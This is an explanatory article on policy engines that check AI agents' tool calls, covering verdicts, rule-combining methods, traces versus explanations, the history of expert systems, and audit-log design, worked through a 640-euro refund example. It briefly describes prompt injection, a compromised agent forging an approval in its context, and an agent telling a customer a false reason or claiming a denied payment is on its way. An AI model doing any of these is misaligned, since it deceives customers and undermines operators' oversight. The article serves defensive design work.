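# Recording and explaining policy decisions about AI agents' actions

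## How a policy engine decides whether an agent may act

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose each step. The agent does everything beyond producing text through tools, which are other pieces of software that do things like search the web, open files or make payments. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and gives it arguments. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud business, sets up a tool named `process_refund` with one argument, the amount in dollars. A call to it contains little more than that name and a number such as 500.

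An agent's call to a payment tool moves no money until separate software reads the call and runs the tool. The operator (the organisation that runs the agent) can have a policy engine check the call before the tool runs. A policy engine is software that tests a proposed action against written rules and returns a decision.

Operators need the check because text that the agent reads, such as a web page or a customer's e-mail, can contain instructions that steer the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Shaw (2026) concludes in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* that an operator therefore cannot rely on the model's own choice of tool, arguments or destination. Putting the rules into the model's instructions doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft points out that those instructions share a stream of text with user input, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's words,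 so they may influence the model but cannot enforce the rules.

Ordinary access control falls short for agents because it decides whether the holder of a credential may use a resource, and with an agent that answer can change from one minute to the next. Microsoft gives the example of an access token for the chat service Slack, which is harmless while the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Rules for agents therefore have to test the circumstances of a call as well as the caller's identity.

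### From proposal to outcome

The enforcement point is the place in the agent's software where an action waits until the policy engine has decided. (Standards documents call it the policy enforcement point, and call the policy engine the policy decision point.) In AWS's tutorial it is a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. A 500-dollar refund passes through it like this:

1. The model writes a call to `process_refund` with the amount 500.
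2. The gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the tool, and submits it to the policy engine together with what it knows about the caller.
3. The policy engine tests the call against the operator's rules and returns a decision.
4. The gateway carries out the decision. Here the amount is under the operator's limit of 1,000 dollars, so the call goes on to the tool and the customer gets the money.

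The third step can involve many operations, as *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) shows for Oathpost, a control layer for agents that Shaw built. The engine first confirms that it has the current version of the policy. It reads counters, such as how many calls the agent has made recently, and looks the tool up in a register. It then evaluates the rules. Afterwards it checks whether an operator has stopped this agent or tool, whether a person has given any approval the call requires, and whether the budget allows the call. It writes a record of the decision to a database before it answers.

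The answer need not be yes or no. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open specification for such checks that the company announced in June 2026, has four main outcomes, which Microsoft calls verdicts:

- allow: the tool runs;
- deny: the enforcement point blocks the call;
- warn: the tool runs, and the enforcement point records or displays a warning;
- escalate: the call waits for a person to approve it, and if there is no route to a person, the enforcement point blocks it.

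Oathpost returns "require approval" where ACS escalates, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly uses "review" for an action that is lawful but consequential enough to need a human decision. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the documentation for the version in the company's governance toolkit, adds a fifth verdict, "transform". For this verdict, the engine returns an altered version of the material it is checking, such as a tool's output with private details redacted, and the enforcement point uses that in place of the original.

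A policy engine may fail to return a usable decision because it has crashed or a database does not respond. A fail-closed system then blocks the action, while a fail-open system lets it run. ACS is fail-closed, so an error while it is running produces a deny. Oathpost lets the operator choose. It defaults to fail-open with an alert, but its documentation recommends fail-closed wherever the operator means to enforce the rules. Oathpost also has an observe mode for trying out a policy without disrupting work, in which a call runs even if the rules deny it. Under either fail-open or observe mode, a tool having run does not prove that a rule allowed it.

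### Rules, defaults and combining methods

A rule has one or more conditions and an effect. Each condition tests the request or its context. The effect, usually allow or deny, is what the rule contributes to the decision when its conditions hold. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from the same toolkit, builds every condition from a field, an operator and a value. For example, `token_count gt 4096` holds when the token count is greater than 4,096. AWS's refund rule allows calls to `process_refund` when the amount is less than 1,000.

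With only that rule in force, the tutorial's reader tries a refund of 500 dollars and then one of 2,000. The engine allows the first and denies the second. No rule forbids the larger refund, but no rule allows it either, so the engine applies its default decision, which is to deny. Agent OS, by contrast, allows an action that no rule covers unless the policy's author sets a different default.

When a policy has several rules, one can allow a request that another denies. A combining method turns their results into one decision. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), the standards body OASIS's draft successor to the access-control language XACML, defines several combining methods and lets users add their own. Two of the methods it defines recur in software for agents.

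The first is "any deny wins", which the standard calls deny-overrides. Cedar, the policy language in which AWS's refund rule is written, combines rules this way. Its engine evaluates every rule it has for the request. It denies the request if any deny rule matches, allows it if only allow rules match, and denies it by default if no rule matches. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a user, Jane, who asks to view a photo that belongs to Kevin and is tagged "Private". One rule lets Jane do anything with that photo, and another forbids everyone except the owner from viewing private photos. Both rules match, so Cedar denies the request.

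The alternative is "first match wins" (first-applicable in the standard). The engine goes through the rules in a fixed order and applies the effect of the first one that matches. Agent OS sorts its rules by a priority number, highest first, and stops at the first match. If Jane's permission had the higher priority, a first-match engine would show her the photo without testing the rule about private photos.

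Cedar's designers chose their method partly so that people could read rules one at a time. A deny rule still applies no matter which allow rules someone adds later. Under first match, any rule higher in the list may decide the request first, so a reader has to know the whole order to know what one rule does. However, first match makes exceptions easy to write, because a narrow rule can be placed above a broad one.

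The two methods can overlap in practice. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, takes the first match, but it tests all deny rules first, then the rules that require a person's confirmation ("ask"), then the allow rules, so a matching deny rule always takes precedence. Docker's own agent uses the same three lists but tests them in the order deny, allow, ask. Suppose a developer allows every command of the version-control program git, but adds an ask rule for `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. Claude Code asks for confirmation before the push, while Docker's agent goes ahead because the broad allow rule matches first. According to Docker's documentation, users who want to be asked should narrow the allow rule.

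Agent OS uses both methods. Within a policy, it applies the first rule that matches. When several policies give conflicting decisions, it offers a choice of strategies for resolving them. In an example from its specification, one policy allows an action with priority 50 and another denies it with priority 10. The deny-overrides strategy would block the action, while the default strategy, which considers only priority, would allow it.

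### Where the checks occur

ACS defines eight interception points, which are moments in an agent's run when the host (the program that runs the agent) must stop and obtain a verdict. They cover more than tool calls because an agent can also do harm earlier, by taking in poisoned text, or later, by putting private data in its final reply.

| Interception point | When it comes | What the rules can examine |
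|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | before a session begins | the agent's configuration and environment |
| `input` | when a user's input arrives | that input, before the model receives it |
| `pre_model_call` | before each call to the model | everything about to go to the model |
| `post_model_call` | after the model responds | the response, before the host acts on it |
| `pre_tool_call` | before a tool runs | the tool's name and arguments |
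| `post_tool_call` | after a tool returns | the tool's output, before the model receives it |
| `output` | before the final reply leaves | the reply |
| `agent_shutdown` | before the session closes | end-of-session conditions, for logging and audit |

Microsoft's own terms vary. Its documentation calls the same eight moments "intervention points", while its launch post of 2 June, *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), lists five broader checkpoints.

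At each point, the host passes ACS a snapshot containing the proposed action and anything else the rules may need, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls or the status of an approval. ACS keeps no state between checks, so a rule about earlier events works only if the host includes those events in the snapshot. Before the rules run, ACS can call classifiers or other language models and attach their results to the request as annotations. A rule can then test a model's output, such as a fraud score, in the same way as it tests an amount. Rules may be written in Cedar or in Rego, the language of the widely used engine Open Policy Agent. Microsoft's sample policy for an agent that sends e-mail binds a Rego rule to `pre_tool_call` and denies any message to a recipient outside the organisation.

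The eight points fix the moment of a check. The operator still has to decide where in the system to put the enforcement point that performs it, and Shaw describes four common places for checking tool calls:

- a wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's own code;
- a gateway in front of a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools;
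- a proxy on the network path, for agents whose code the operator does not control;
- a hook, a piece of code that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

The choice of where to check a call limits which rules can work. In Oathpost, the wrapper has access to every argument of a call but not to its network destination. The network proxy has access to the destination, but the only arguments it has are the top-level fields in the body of the web request. A rule about approved web addresses therefore can't work at the wrapper.

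### A refund of 640 euros

Suppose that a shop runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer complains about an order that has already arrived, and the model proposes to pay back 640 euros. The enforcement point holds the call and sends the policy engine this request:

| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | the refund tool, which is on the shop's list of permitted tools |
| Amount | 640 euros |
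| Order status | delivered |
| Human approval | none |
| Fraud score | 0.83, from a classifier |
| Customer's region | missing from the record |

The shop's policy has five rules and a default:

| Rule | Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | deny | the tool is not on the list |
| 2 | deny | the refund is over 500 euros, and no person has approved it |
| 3 | deny | the fraud score is 0.8 or more |
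| 4 | deny | the customer's region is under sanctions |
| 5 | allow | the refund is at most 1,000 euros, and the order status is "delivered" |
| Default | deny | no rule matches |

The policy engine denies the refund, and would do so under either combining method with the rules in the order printed. The enforcement point blocks the call, so the customer's 640 euros stay with the shop. The agent receives only the word "denied", which is too little to answer most of the questions that the customer or the shop's staff are likely to have.

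## How a trace differs from an explanation

Instead of reporting only "denied", a policy engine can write a trace, a machine-readable record of how it evaluated its rules for one request. A person or program can then use the trace to write an explanation, an account of the decision whose content and wording are chosen to answer a particular reader's question.

Suppose the shop's engine uses "any deny wins", so it goes through all five rules, though it cannot evaluate rule 4 without the customer's region. An employee at the support desk knows that the agent may refund delivered orders up to 1,000 euros, and asks why it didn't refund this one. The left column of the table below shows the engine's trace. The right column shows a two-sentence answer, with each sentence beside the rule that supports it.

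| Trace | Explanation for the employee |
|---|---|
| request: refund tool; 640 euros; delivered; approval none | |
| rule 1: deny; not matched (tool is on the list) | |
| rule 2: deny; matched (640 > 500; approval = none) | The policy engine denied the refund because it is over 500 euros and nobody has approved it. |
| rule 3: deny; matched (0.83 ≥ 0.8) | Approval alone would not release the money, because the fraud score of 0.83 also blocks it. |
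| rule 4: deny; not evaluated (region missing) | |
| rule 5: allow; matched (640 ≤ 1,000; status = delivered) | |
| method: any deny wins; decision: deny | |

The answer mentions two of the five rules. It leaves out rule 5 because the employee already assumed that rule when asking the question. Someone who maintains the policy would probably look at rule 4 first, since a missing region may point to a fault in the customer database that affects many other orders, though the employee did not ask about that.

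| | Trace | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | to show how the engine reached its decision | to answer one question about the decision |
| Completeness | every rule, and every value the engine used | as much as the answer needs |
| Selection | none | depends on the question and the reader |
| Reader | software, auditors, the policy's maintainers | whoever asked, such as an employee or a customer |
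| Wording | fixed field names and rule identifiers | ordinary language that the reader knows |
| Test | complete and reproducible | faithful, and an answer to the question asked |

A trace is complete if it accounts for every rule, including rules that had no effect, which an explanation can omit. It is reproducible if running the stored request against the stored policy version, a procedure called replay, gives the same decision.

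An explanation is faithful if the trace supports every claim it makes about the decision, but a faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful. The employee learns almost nothing from "The engine denied the refund because a deny rule matched," even though it is faithful. "The engine denied the refund because this customer claims too often" would answer the employee's question, but nothing in the trace supports it.

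Neither column gives the shop's reason for setting the threshold at 500 euros. Such a reason, called a justification, explains why the rule exists, and evaluating the rule does not reveal it. Researchers learned to separate justifications from traces by building medical programs whose users kept asking for justifications.

### MYCIN and the missing reasons

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applied rules collected from human specialists. Stanford researchers built it in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend drugs. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained itself. The researchers built every rule from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a readable sentence.

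When MYCIN prompted a physician for a fact, the physician could type WHY. In one session, the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. WHY displayed rule 37, with the conditions that MYCIN had already established (the organism's stain, its shape and its use of oxygen) and the one still open. If the infection came from outside the hospital, the rule gave strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displayed rule 3, which used the family to identify the organism. The physician could also type HOW to see how MYCIN had established a fact. For the result of the stain test, it displayed "You said so", with the number of the earlier question.

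These answers came from a stored record the developers called the history tree. For each goal, it listed the rules MYCIN had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why. For example, one entry records that rule 9 failed at its first clause. A policy engine's trace contains similar information.

Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, describes trying to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules through a tutoring program named GUIDON. He had expected the explanation facility to serve students well, but it could help them very little. One of his examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact because MYCIN can prescribe correctly without them. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*,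 recalls that this rule had puzzled him since his first months on the project, when he wrote an essay asking why it was so hard to understand.

A trace also doesn't show why rule 2 of the refund policy uses 500 euros. The shop may have chosen that amount because its insurer covers losses up to it, or because a manager preferred a round number. In either case, the engine would deny the refund and write the same trace.

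The order of rules and their conditions can also hide reasons. Clancey found that the order of conditions within a MYCIN rule often reflected its author's intent. For example, one rule tests whether the patient is over 17 before it tests for alcoholism, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. But MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in order of their numbers, which had no medical meaning. A reader of the program's output could not tell which order was meaningful. Similarly, the trace of a first-match policy can show that one rule came before another, but not whether someone put the earlier rule there as a deliberate exception.

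Anyone supplying the missing reasons must decide how far to go. Clancey expands the tetracycline rule into a chain of reasons in which the drug binds in bone, this discolours the teeth, and the discolouration is an undesirable change in the body. A reader could ask for a further reason at each link, and the answers would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. In practice, people stop asking when the explanation reaches something they already accept, such as that a child should not have black teeth. The right stopping point therefore depends on what the reader knows, and a trace has none because its readers know different things.

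A justification is also less certain than a trace. Physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. Medical students learned to associate low sugar in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria "eating glucose". Biologists later discredited this account, but the sign remained useful. By 1993 Clancey regarded justifications as design rationales written after the fact. They help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but they do not prove the rule right. Anyone who stores a justification beside a rule should therefore label it as the rule author's statement, separate from the engine's results.

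Justifications matter most in unusual cases. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule sensibly because they can reason about what the rule is for. A manager deciding whether to approve the 640-euro refund needs to reason about the limit in the same way. If the limit exists to catch fraud, the manager should look into the customer's claim. If it exists to protect the shop's cash flow, the bank balance matters more.

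### Recording the reasons in advance

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, studied the same gap in a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is too large. In spring 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him questions aloud. They asked about the program's methods and the meaning of its prompts, but they also wanted to know whether its advice was reasonable. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout answered that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The trials were informal, and he did not analyse the recordings statistically.

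The program could translate its code and its execution record into English, which was enough to answer questions about its method, but even those answers could be confusing. For a patient with a severe thyroid deficiency, the printed account listed four steps that followed from the finding. Three only updated the program's internal lists. The fourth set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and the physician had to infer that the program was about to lower the dose.

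A policy engine does similar preparatory work. Oathpost, for instance, confirms the policy version and reads its counters before it evaluates any rule. Those steps belong in the trace because a stale policy or a wrong counter can change the decision, but in most explanations they would only confuse the reader.

Swartout compares an expert system to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The system's designers knew the reasons for its steps but didn't need to write them into the code. Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the digitalis advisor and recorded its own design choices.

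XPLAIN used a model of medical facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's rhythm. It also used a set of general principles, including one to reduce the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that makes it more dangerous. XPLAIN searched the model for conditions that fitted this principle and found low potassium and high calcium. It wrote a dose-reducing step for each and saved the match. When a physician later asked why the advisor requested a potassium reading, XPLAIN could use the saved match to describe the danger to the heart. If the physician then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer and pointed out the similarity to potassium.

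XPLAIN therefore recorded its justifications while writing the advisor, before any patient's case came up. Similarly, if policy authors do not write down why a rule exists when they create it, logging at the time of a decision will not recover the reason.

Few operators are likely to go as far as Swartout did. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) reported that developers had been slow to adopt the framework that followed XPLAIN. The framework required them to encode a layer of abstract knowledge that the system did not need to reach its answers. Writing a sentence of justification beside each rule takes much less work, but someone can change the rule and forget to change the sentence, a weakness Swartout found in all prewritten explanations.

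### A separate line of explanation

Even a program with good justifications may reason in an order that makes a poor explanation. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that the explanation facilities of their time suited a system's maintenance engineers far better than its users, because the output was little more than a trace. They held that a good explanation often has to reorganise the program's reasoning substantially and add information the program never used.

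Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the "line of reasoning" that a program follows from the "line of explanation" that a separate process constructs. He compares this to how human experts describe solving a problem. They rarely remember every step, so they combine what they do remember with textbook knowledge into a plausible account.

Wick and Thompson built a prototype of such a process, called REX. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) describes how it works. The expert system first produces clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects some of them. The explainer then searches its own store of knowledge for concepts that connect the clues with the conclusion, and another module puts the result into English.

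This freedom is riskier for a policy engine than for a medical program. Wick suggests that if a system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explainer could substitute one that is easier to follow. This is defensible in diagnosis because a bacterium either caused the infection or did not, so a sound argument for the conclusion is useful to a physician even if the program reached it another way. With the refund, there is no independent fact for a substitute argument to establish. The engine denied it because rules 2 and 3 matched. An explanation that cited the customer's missing region might sound reasonable and would lead to the same outcome, but it would be false. An explainer for policy decisions can change the order and emphasis and add background, as Wick and Thompson proposed, but it has to use the rules that the trace shows decided the outcome.

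Barzilay and colleagues objected to REX because the explainer has to repeat much of the reasoning that the expert system has already done. They built their alternative into the Security Assistant, a program that recommended defences for computer systems. They gave the program a second set of concepts and relations, modelled on how a specialist would explain the subject to other people, and the program filled these in as it reasoned. The explanation software could then use the result to produce either a one-sentence recommendation with links to further questions or a full paragraph. The design still separates the explanation from the reasoning, but the explainer does not have to work out afterwards what might have led to the conclusion.

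### What people want to know when they ask why

Research on how people explain things to each other gives another reason to distinguish a trace from an explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil.

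The same question about the refund can have different foils. The support employee expected the engine to allow the refund, and the answer is in rules 2 and 3. The customer may be thinking of a 450-euro refund that the shop paid last week. To answer the customer, someone has to compare the two traces and find what changed, which may be only the amount or may include the fraud score. A manager might wonder why the engine denied the call instead of holding it for approval. It did so because rule 2 has the effect "deny" and no rule in the policy has the effect "escalate". The trace records what each rule did, so the writer has to look at the policy itself to find an option that it lacks.

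Knowing the foil, the case the event is being compared with, makes an explanation easier to write. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that explaining a contrast requires only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. The refund tool was on the permitted list last week as well, so rule 1 can't explain why this week's refund failed.

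People also expect an explanation to be selective. According to Miller, they rarely want the complete cause of an event and are used to picking one or two causes from very many, a choice influenced by cognitive biases. An operator therefore needs the full trace to check the selection. A support desk that mentioned only the missing approval would be accurate, but the customer might wait days for a manager's signature and then be blocked by the fraud rule.

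Miller found that probabilities and statistical generalisations are unsatisfying explanations unless they come with an underlying cause. "Your fraud score is 0.83" is accurate, but it does not tell the customer what produced the score. The trace cannot show this either if the engine received only a number from the classifier.

Finally, Miller describes explanation as social, meaning that the person who explains takes account of what the other person already believes. Wallis and Shortliffe observed that MYCIN did not adapt its answers to the questioner's aims or knowledge. For example, one of its rules recommends a pair of antibiotics but does not include the fact that they work better together. A specialist would know this, but a novice might need to be told.

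Most of the research Miller reviews is about how people explain things to each other. He argues that people will have the same expectations of machines. This is plausible, but experiments with readers of actual policy decisions are a better test of any particular design.

### When a readable trace is enough

Some developers would say that a well-written trace is already an explanation. Scott and colleagues, who developed MYCIN, thought that an explanation could consist of printing the program's rules if those rules adequately showed, without programming details, why the program acted.

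Swartout criticizes the approach but grants that text generated directly from a program's code and records is bound to agree with what the program does. Each later step of selecting or rewording that text can introduce a mistake, so a policy author testing a new rule in Oathpost's observe mode is better off with the trace than with a paraphrase.

Policy engines also avoid some of MYCIN's problems. Lacave and Diez note that MYCIN's output lost coherence when many rules formed a chain, each using the previous rule's conclusion as a condition. Barzilay and colleagues likewise report that paraphrasing such a chain does not make it easy to understand. The refund policy has no chains because each of its rules tests the request directly. Larger policies may contain chains, since languages such as Rego let one rule refer to another.

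Readable wording matters as much as structure. Swartout notes that the names in the code appear almost unchanged in the generated text, so they have to mean something to the user. "Amount over 500, approval none" is clear to almost anyone at the shop, but a condition named `lim2_chk` would need translating even if it were the only one in the policy.

A trace can therefore serve as the explanation when the policy has few rules in familiar terms, the reader knows how the engine combines them, and the question is how the engine reached its decision. The seven lines at the start of this section are probably enough for the shop's fraud analyst, but not for the customer, who doesn't know that one deny rule overrides an allow rule. Even a perfectly readable trace wouldn't show the analyst why the threshold is 0.8.

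### The agent's own records

An operator usually has two other records of the refund, either of which is easy to mistake for the policy engine's trace. One is the execution trace, the log of what the agent itself did. It would contain the customer's complaint, the agent's lookup of the order, the call to the refund tool and the result, "denied". It would not contain any of the five rules, because they ran in separate software.

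Execution traces are good evidence about the agent. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning a trace into a structured report and then a short narrative for ordinary users. The method breaks the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it checks whether the agent acted as if a requirement was satisfied and whether the log contains evidence that it was. The report flags any mismatch between the two. Software also checks that each item marked as satisfied points to a place in the log.

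This method could show that the refund agent told the customer the money was on its way when the log recorded "denied". It could not show that rule 2 had matched, because the log did not record the match.

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) used execution traces to find out why agents fail. A language model read the logs of agents working on two sets of test tasks, one about airline customer service, and marked which standards of good behaviour each run had violated, without information about which runs had succeeded. Inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times more common in failed runs, and it reduced the probability of success by 49%. Such results help a developer improve an agent, but they concern the agent's behaviour, not the rules an operator has placed around it.

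The other record is the agent's stated reasons, the text in which the model describes its own thinking. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that these self-reports can differ from what caused the behaviour. They recommend linking each stated intention to the action and tool output that followed, so that readers can see where they differ.

For the refund, even an accurate record of the model's thinking would explain only why the agent proposed to pay 640 euros. The policy engine denied the payment afterwards, and the agent received one word about the denial. If the customer asks what went wrong, the model may well produce a fluent answer, perhaps that the return period has expired, but that answer would be a guess. An operator who wants the agent to give the true reason has to supply it from the policy engine's trace.

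## Recording the request, the policy version and the outcome

A trace of the 640-euro refund is of little use if nobody can tell which request it belongs to or which version of the policy the engine applied. The shop therefore needs to record some basic fields before any detail about individual rules.

| Field | Value for the refund | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | `d-4471` | If the customer tried twice, staff cannot tell which attempt an entry describes. |
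| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:22 UTC | Nobody can place the decision among other events. |
| Agent, and the person it acts for | refund agent; customer 20881 | Staff cannot trace the request to whoever started it. |
| Action and arguments | refund tool; order 55172; 640 euros | The amount that rule 2 tested is lost. |
| Context snapshot | delivered; no approval; fraud score 0.83; region missing | A later lookup returns newer facts, such as an approval given the next day. |
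| Policy version | refund policy, revision `9c41e07` | Staff may explain the decision from rules that have since changed. |
| Outcome | deny | Nobody knows what the engine decided. |
| Enforcement | enforced; call blocked | In observe mode, the same "deny" could stand beside a completed payment. |
| Link to the execution trace | conversation 8812, step 6 | Nobody can find the complaint that led to the call. |

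The context snapshot is a stored copy of the facts the policy engine received when it made its decision. It also has to mark which facts were missing. If the record left out the customer's region, a later reader could not tell whether the engine had lacked it or the log had omitted it.

A snapshot also preserves any false facts the engine received. Microsoft warns that if the software supplying the context runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised agent could tamper with it. The engine would then log a forged approval as if a manager had given it. For high-security systems, Microsoft recommends running the policy engine in a separate process or signing the context fields.

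### Two log formats compared

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose engine, and the sample event in its *Decision Logs* concerns an ordinary web request to read `/salary/bob`. The event contains the request, the result "true" and several identifiers. Agent OS, part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, requires an audit entry with five fields for every decision, and a few more fields in special cases. The table matches both formats to the fields the shop needs.

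| Field | OPA decision log | Agent OS audit entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | `decision_id` | not required |
| Time | `timestamp` | `timestamp` |
| Agent and person | in `input`, if the caller supplies them; `requested_by` identifies the client | in `context_snapshot`, if the host supplies them |
| Action and arguments | `input` | `context_snapshot` |
| Context snapshot | `input`, plus `nd_builtin_cache` for outside lookups | `context_snapshot` |
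| Policy and version | `path` for the query; `bundles`, with a `revision` for each | `policy`, a name; `policy_chain` if the engine merged several policies |
| Outcome | `result` | `action` |
| Enforcement | none | none |
| Link to the execution trace | `trace_id`, `span_id` | not required |

(Both can also name rules: OPA lists the identifiers of rules that succeeded, if their authors assigned any, and Agent OS names the matched rule.)

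In the sample, OPA's `requested_by` field holds a network address, which for an agent behind a gateway would be the gateway's. The shop therefore has to include the identities of the agent and the customer in the input. OPA's `trace_id` follows a request through several services, so it helps staff find the agent's execution trace. It does not refer to a trace of the engine's rule evaluation.

Neither format has a field for whether the decision was enforced. OPA has no record of what the caller does with its answer. But it returns the decision identifier with the answer, so the shop's enforcement point can write a second entry under the same identifier, stating whether it blocked the call, let it run in observe mode or failed open. Agent OS emits a separate event when it blocks a tool call, but its required audit entry has no identifier linking it to that event.

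The toolkit has a second, fuller format for networks of agents. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* gives each entry in this format an identifier and fields for the policy version, the approver and a link to the execution trace. Most of those fields are optional, and so is the field for the policy engine's decision. The `outcome` field defaults to "success", so if a program logs the denied refund without setting `outcome`, the entry will show "success" beside "deny".

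Anyone combining the two Microsoft formats also has to translate the field name `action`. It means the engine's verdict, such as "deny", in the Agent OS entry, but whatever the agent tried to do in the fuller entry.

### Replaying a decision

With these fields, an investigator can replay the refund decision by loading revision `9c41e07`, submitting the stored request and snapshot, and comparing the new decision with the recorded one. A match shows that this policy and these facts lead to a denial, though the facts may have been wrong. Replay can also regenerate the result of every rule, so a shop that kept only the inputs may still produce a full trace later.

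A request should be replayed against the policy version that was in force when it was decided. Suppose the shop raises the limit in rule 2 to 700 euros in January. If staff replay December's request against the new policy, rule 2 will not match, and they may tell the customer that the fraud score was the only obstacle.

OPA usually loads its rules and data in packages called bundles. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, a bundle can carry a revision, which is any text its publisher chooses. The documentation's example is a Git commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the files. A hand-written label such as "refunds-v3" is less reliable because someone can edit the rules and forget to update the label. The operator also has to keep the old bundles, since a revision doesn't contain the policy itself.

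The `version` field in an Agent OS policy file identifies the file format, so two different policies can both be version 1.0. The objects that apply policies inside agent frameworks have their own version, and Microsoft requires changes to that version to be auditable, but the basic audit entry need not include it. An operator using that entry should add a hash of the policy's contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.

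The data a policy uses can change even when its rules do not. Rule 4 depends on a list of sanctioned regions, which governments revise. By default, an OPA bundle supplies all the engine's data, so the bundle's revision covers the list too. If operators restrict the bundle to part of the data and load the rest from elsewhere, they need to version the rest separately or copy the values the engine used into the snapshot.

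The hardest facts to reproduce are those that a rule looks up during evaluation. A Rego rule can call `http.send`, which makes a web request, and the same request may return something different next month. Open Policy Agent can save the arguments and result of each such call in `nd_builtin_cache`, a field intended for debugging and replay, but this is off by default, according to its configuration reference.

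Even with the setting on, OPA deletes the whole field and keeps the rest of the event if the event would otherwise be too large for one upload. The default upload limit is 32,768 bytes after compression. OPA's developers set this limit because a web response can be almost any size, and they preferred a partial record to none. As a result, the decisions that relied on the largest lookups are the hardest to replay. The documentation doesn't describe any marker showing the deletion, so a missing field doesn't prove that the policy made no outside calls.

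The shop can avoid this problem by having its enforcement point fetch the facts first and pass them in with the request, as in Microsoft's ACS. The snapshot then includes the fraud score of 0.83, and a replay uses that score without running the classifier again.

The engine can also change. Rego has two syntax versions, and a bundle can declare which one its files use. OPA's sample event includes the engine's release number, which the shop should keep for the same reason.

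### Writing the trace now or rebuilding it later

An operator can write the full trace when the engine decides, or assemble it from other records when someone asks for it. Microsoft's *ADR-0018*, a short design record, compares these options for the toolkit's "decision bill of materials", a document listing everything that contributed to a decision. Writing the document at decision time would give a complete account, but every stage of processing would have to report to the software that assembles it. Microsoft's developers chose to assemble it on demand, which adds no work while the agent waits and needs no cooperation from the agent.

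The rebuilding software queries four sources:

1. It searches the audit log for the decision, by trace identifier or by agent and time. The default window is five seconds on either side.
2. It looks up the agent's trust score, a rating the toolkit gives each agent, as it stood at that moment.
3. It retrieves the policy evaluations and the policies then in force.
4. It collects timing records from the other services involved.

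The software then calculates what share of five required fields it could fill. Microsoft's *Tutorial 50* demonstrates this with an agent that transfers money. The audit log alone records the agent, the type of action and the outcome, which fills 60% of the fields. Adding the trust score brings the share to 80%, and adding the list of rules evaluated brings it to 100%.

That score is misleading for anyone who wants to check the decision, because the required fields do not include the action's arguments, the context snapshot or the policy version. In the tutorial, the finished document shows that a rule named `max-transfer` allowed the transfer. But none of the sources contains the amount, so an auditor cannot tell whether the rule worked.

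Microsoft describes rebuilding the document as slower than writing it in advance "but complete". A rebuilt document can only include what some system stored, so it will lack the amount if none stored it.

The sources also have to return the data that applied at the requested time. The tutorial's stand-ins ignore that time and return their current data, which is harmless in a demonstration. If a real policy source worked that way, looking up a December refund in January would return January's rules. Separately, if an agent makes several calls within ten seconds, a search by agent and time may return entries that belong to its other calls.

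Microsoft's objection to writing early is weaker for the basic fields. The policy engine already has the request, the snapshot and its own policy when it decides, so no other component has to report them. The delay should also be small, since Microsoft's audit specification requires software to create an entry in under a millisecond, not counting storage. An operator should write these fields immediately and add later only what other systems reliably keep, such as network timings.

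The operator could leave the rule-by-rule results out of the record and recompute them by replay, but only if the operator is sure that replay will work. For a policy as small as the shop's, the results add only a few hundred bytes to each record, so storing them is better than depending on replay.

### Removing private data

The snapshot is the most useful part of the record for replay, and also the part most likely to contain names, passwords or messages. OPA lets operators write masking rules, which it applies before an event leaves the engine. A rule can delete a value or replace it with text such as "\*\*REDACTED\*\*". OPA lists the location of each deleted value under `erased` and of each replaced value under `masked`, so a reader can see, for instance, that the request had a password field without learning the password.

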